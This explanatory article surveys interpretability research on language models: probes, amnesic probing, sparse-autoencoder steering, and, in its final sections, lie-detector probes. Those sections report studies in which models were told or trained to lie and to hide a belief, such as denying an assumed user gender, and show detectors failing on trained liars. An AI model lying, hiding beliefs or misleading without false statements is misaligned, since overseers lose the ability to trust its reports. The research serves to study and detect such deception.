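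Interventions can mislead too. If nearly all the cubes are red, a probe for colour may rely partly on c₁. Deleting the direction the probe found would then make the model worse at naming shapes, so colour would seem to matter for that task when it doesn't.

### Properties that the task never needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then checked whether a probe could still find it. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000 of 393,000 training pairs. They built similar sets with only singular subjects and with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

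The table shows results for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Chance accuracy is 50%, and the probe's training and test data share no words that reveal the answer.

| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
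| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from about 82% to 61%, which is still above chance. In a synthetic experiment, networks even encoded a property that was pure noise for the task. The control sets weren't perfectly uniform, because the automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with the reference labels only 88% to 89% of the time. But a few misclassified sentences could hardly explain why the two columns are almost equal.

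### Removing the information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly. They removed from a model's vectors the direction w that a linear probe for a property relied on:

h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

The new vector h′ has no component along w, so that probe can no longer tell the values apart. Another probe may still succeed using a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe was more than one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common value. For a property with many values, each round removes several directions.

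They applied this to the last layer of BERT, whose vectors have 768 entries, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, the model was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions (%) |
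|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The evidence for use is clearest for parts of speech. Removing the 12-tag version lowered word accuracy by 32 points, compared with fewer than 5 for removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tag back to the model and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered fully, so the loss of the tag was enough to explain the drop. The evidence is much weaker for grammatical relations. Removing them deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Returning the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%.

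A probe could find phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing that information from the representation did not reduce the model's word prediction accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much word prediction accuracy fell after removal, although six properties are too few to measure a correlation reliably.

In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the experimenters hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered its score by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. So the model probably makes slight use of phrase boundaries in the setting it was trained for. The method also deletes only what linear probes can find, and when applied at the last layer it can't show whether earlier layers had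 already used the information.

Current papers often respect this limit. Dimofte and colleagues, for example, cite both studies and make no causal claims.

### Sparse autoencoders

Deleting hundreds of directions is a blunt test. It would be more informative to change one concept and leave everything else alone, but a single entry of a language model's activation vector usually responds to several unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders try to re-express the vector in cleaner units. In the simplest version, an encoder turns the activation h into a longer vector f, and a reconstruction network turns f back into an approximation of h:

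f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are called features. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Each feature has its own column d_i in W_dec, so the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The features have no labels during training, so researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to.

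Mueller and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using their sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. The activations came mostly from the middle layer. Besides the simple version, they used a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps only the 128 strongest features for each input, and a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between two sentences' activations and was trained on the last layer.

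The features scored high on informativeness (I), explicitness (E) and modularity (D), but low on compactness (C) because each concept was spread over many features. Adding features to a linear probe typically stopped helping much after about ten. From these scores, Mueller and colleagues predicted that changing one feature might not change its concept, because other features would still encode it, but would leave unrelated concepts unchanged.

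### Steering one feature at a time

For each value of each concept, such as "science", they took the feature whose activity correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so the change to the activation is simply

h̃ = h + (5 m_i − f_i) d_i

where m_i is the feature's highest value. They then measured the change Δ_ij in the log-odds of every concept value j at the model's last layer. The selectivity of feature i is

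selectivity_i = |Δ_ii| / Σ_j |Δ_ij|

where the sum covers the values of the other concepts. For "science", it leaves out the other domains, since making a text more scientific should make it less like news. The matching score for a concept, independence, divides the effect of its own feature by the summed effects of the features for other concepts.

There are eleven values, so "science" has seven unrelated ones. A feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity score of 1/7, or 0.14, and a perfectly selective feature would have an infinite score. The table gives the average scores, with the best single score in brackets.

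| Sparse autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia, independence | Pythia, selectivity | Gemma, independence | Gemma, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Simple (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
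| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept, but it also changed unrelated ones. At a selectivity of 0.3, a "science" feature moves each unrelated value about half as much, on average, as it moves "science". Even at 0.84, the best average in the table, the side effects are about a sixth of the main effect. Selectivity didn't consistently worsen when positive sentiment and science coincided more often in the autoencoder's training data, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

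D failed to predict this partly because it depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder's weights determine. Steering instead moves the activation along d_i, which belongs to the reconstruction network, and the later layers determine how this affects the output. A feature can be active only for scientific sentences even though its direction also pushes those layers towards positive sentiment. Low compactness may also contribute. If ten features normally rise together in scientific text, raising one of them far beyond its usual range produces an activation unlike that of any real sentence.

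Mueller and colleagues measured the effects with another probe, a linear one trained on the last layer. They checked that it performed at chance on unrelated concepts and concluded that the side effects came from the features, not from the probe. But that check used ordinary sentences, and nobody knows how accurate the probe is on activations that contain a feature at five times its maximum, so some of the measured side effects could be the probe's errors. The only evidence from generated text is a few examples. In one, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a box of pencils, and after steering towards science it wrote about a girl born with a rare genetic disorder. Counting the concepts in many such continuations would be a more convincing test.

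### Why additive effects need not be selective

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features interfere with one another inside the model and found almost no interaction. They steered two features separately, added the two effects on a concept's log-odds, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. Over strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum, the sums predicted the joint effects with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, model and concept in the comparison.

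An invented example shows how this fits with poor selectivity:

| Steering | Change in log-odds of "science" | Change in log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature alone | +2 | +1 |
| Positive feature alone | +0.5 | +3 |
| Both | +2.5 | +4 |

The effects add up exactly, even though each feature moves both concepts. Effects add up this way in any linear system. If the log-odds of concept j are u_j · h plus a constant, moving h by s along d_i changes them by s(u_j · d_i), and two such changes add up whatever their directions. Selective steering also requires u_j · d_i to be zero for every unrelated concept.

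The measurement is probably somewhat biased towards additivity, because the steering direction stays in the residual stream up to the last layer, where a linear probe reads it. Additivity is still useful, because someone who has measured each feature's side effects can predict the effect of steering several together. But two features can affect the same concept even if they don't interact.

### Features that detect and features that control

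Another explanation is that the experimenters steered the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. For each feature, they multiplied its direction d_i by the model's output weights to get the twenty words the feature should promote most. They then took the words that activate the feature most strongly, and defined the input score as the share of those words that appear in this list.

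For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. If r is the rank of the best-placed word on the list, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

and the output score is the increase in P caused by the amplification.

One study scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third of the layers tended to show the reverse. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it had no effect until the model's output degenerated into repeating "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence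 about a girl with messy hair.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, but this follows partly from the definitions. A feature that fires on "ice" and promotes "cream" has an input score of 0, even though it detects "ice". The result therefore means that features rarely promote the words that activate them, and output features may still detect something in the input.

The practical advice to filter features by output score is better supported, though the benefit is smaller than the paper's headline suggests. On the steering benchmark AxBench, features from layers 20 and 31 of the larger model averaged 0.29 and 0.39. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised those averages to 0.55 and 0.47. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against the lower scores AxBench had published. Compared with their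 own unfiltered results, the scores rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also discards concepts whose features have low output scores, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer one of those concepts. Even with the filter, steering scored well below asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 1.07.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) still lists comparing average activations between two groups of texts as one of the two main ways to choose features for steering, along with searching through written descriptions of features. Selecting by activation finds features that detect a concept but may not control it.

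Mueller and colleagues had also chosen their features by correlation, so they repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the last-layer probe's output. They multiplied each feature's activity by the gradient of the probe's output with respect to that feature, and steered the feature with the highest average product. The effects on the intended concepts became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing features that control the output therefore didn't solve the problem, at least with a method that selects for large effects and doesn't penalise side effects.

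### The same picture from two networks

A model's output, like the information that can be decoded from it, reveals little about how its parts work. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. One came from Picbreeder, an online project in which people evolved pictures by repeatedly selecting variants of earlier ones. The researchers trained the other with ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

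Because the input is only a position, one can compute a hidden neuron's activity at every pixel and display it as an image. The evolved network built the skull from orderly, reusable patterns, while the trained network's neurons looked disorganised. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that changing one behaviour disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that large models trained in the usual way have the same flaw, and that it harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

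Their evidence is these neuron images and pictures made by gradually changing single weights, which varied the underlying concepts much better in the evolved network. They didn't test whether a probe could decode the skull's features from either network. A probe could well decode them even from a fractured code. Suppose one group of neurons stores an object's size when the object is on the left and is silent otherwise, and another group does the same on the right. A linear probe can recover the size in both positions just by adding the two groups, but someone editing the model would have to find and change both.

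The hypothesis is plausible for large models but far from established. A network that draws one picture is a very small test case, and the two networks differ in their whole history as well as in the training algorithm. Mueller and colleagues found that concepts were spread over many features and that steering them had side effects, which resembles both halves of the hypothesis. But they measured features of autoencoders, which may split concepts that the language model keeps together.

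### Does the model believe the statement?

Some researchers hope to use probes as lie detectors that reveal whether a language model represents a statement as true, even when it writes the opposite. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes did fairly well on topics left out of the training data.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b. Probes on the last layer were 83% accurate on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so these probes accounted for it only partly. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53%.

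They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. Its probe gives a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation the probability p⁻, and training minimises

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Probes trained on the last layer gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect negation.

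More varied training data might fix both failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann raise the deeper objection that experimenters can only label statements whose truth is clear to them. For those statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online", so a probe for any of these properties would score well. Testing for logical consistency doesn't distinguish them either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed also adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed.

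Even a probe that tracks truth perfectly might not reveal a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an investor whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but these forecasts are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle doesn't act on them. Following a paper by Harding, they therefore count a representation as a belief only if the model uses the represented information and the representation can be wrong. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as standards, each of which a representation can meet to some degree. It leaves open whether any language model meets them.

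Others have replied with better definitions of belief and better probes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as having a belief only if it answers related questions consistently, and reports that larger models do so more often. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions in earlier methods and replaces the usual two-class probe with a multiclass one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It then tests whether nine probes recover that belief while the model plays a character who holds the opposite view.

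The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they knew. They then trained 13 models to hide something. For example, some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning stated the hidden belief, to make sure the denial was a lie and not a learned phrase.

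The study compared two probes and a classifier that does not use activations. One probe reads the model's activations during its answer, and the other reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The classifier uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

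| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUC, told to lie | AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the follow-up | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUC of 0.75 means that it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its threshold, set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place for these models. This failure matters in practice because a deployed detector needs a threshold, but the activations still contained some information about the lie. Thresholds had already caused trouble in the original tests of this type of probe, where the share of lies caught fell from at least 96% to 73% after Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published code.

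The follow-up probe's drop is easier to explain. The probe reached 0.85 on models that were only told to keep the gender secret, so its drop on the trained models seems to come from the training rather than the kind of lie. A separate language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the answers selected for the test favoured it, because every lie had visible evidence in the reasoning.

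Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might still help as one of several tools for auditing a model, but can't support confident claims about what it believes. Verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so their tests can only include lies that some method can already expose. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a probe that correctly classified every statement as true or false would miss some deception.

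None of the scores in the table measures whether the model uses what the probe reads. The most direct evidence of use comes from the models' behaviour on new tasks. When asked to translate a sentence into French, a model trained to assume a female user chose feminine word forms, although the request didn't mention gender. On such tasks, the newer of the two base models in the study relied on the trained assumption 78% of the time. So the hidden belief affects what the model writes, but the probe may be reading something else that is correlated with it. One could check by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the French changes from feminine to masculine.
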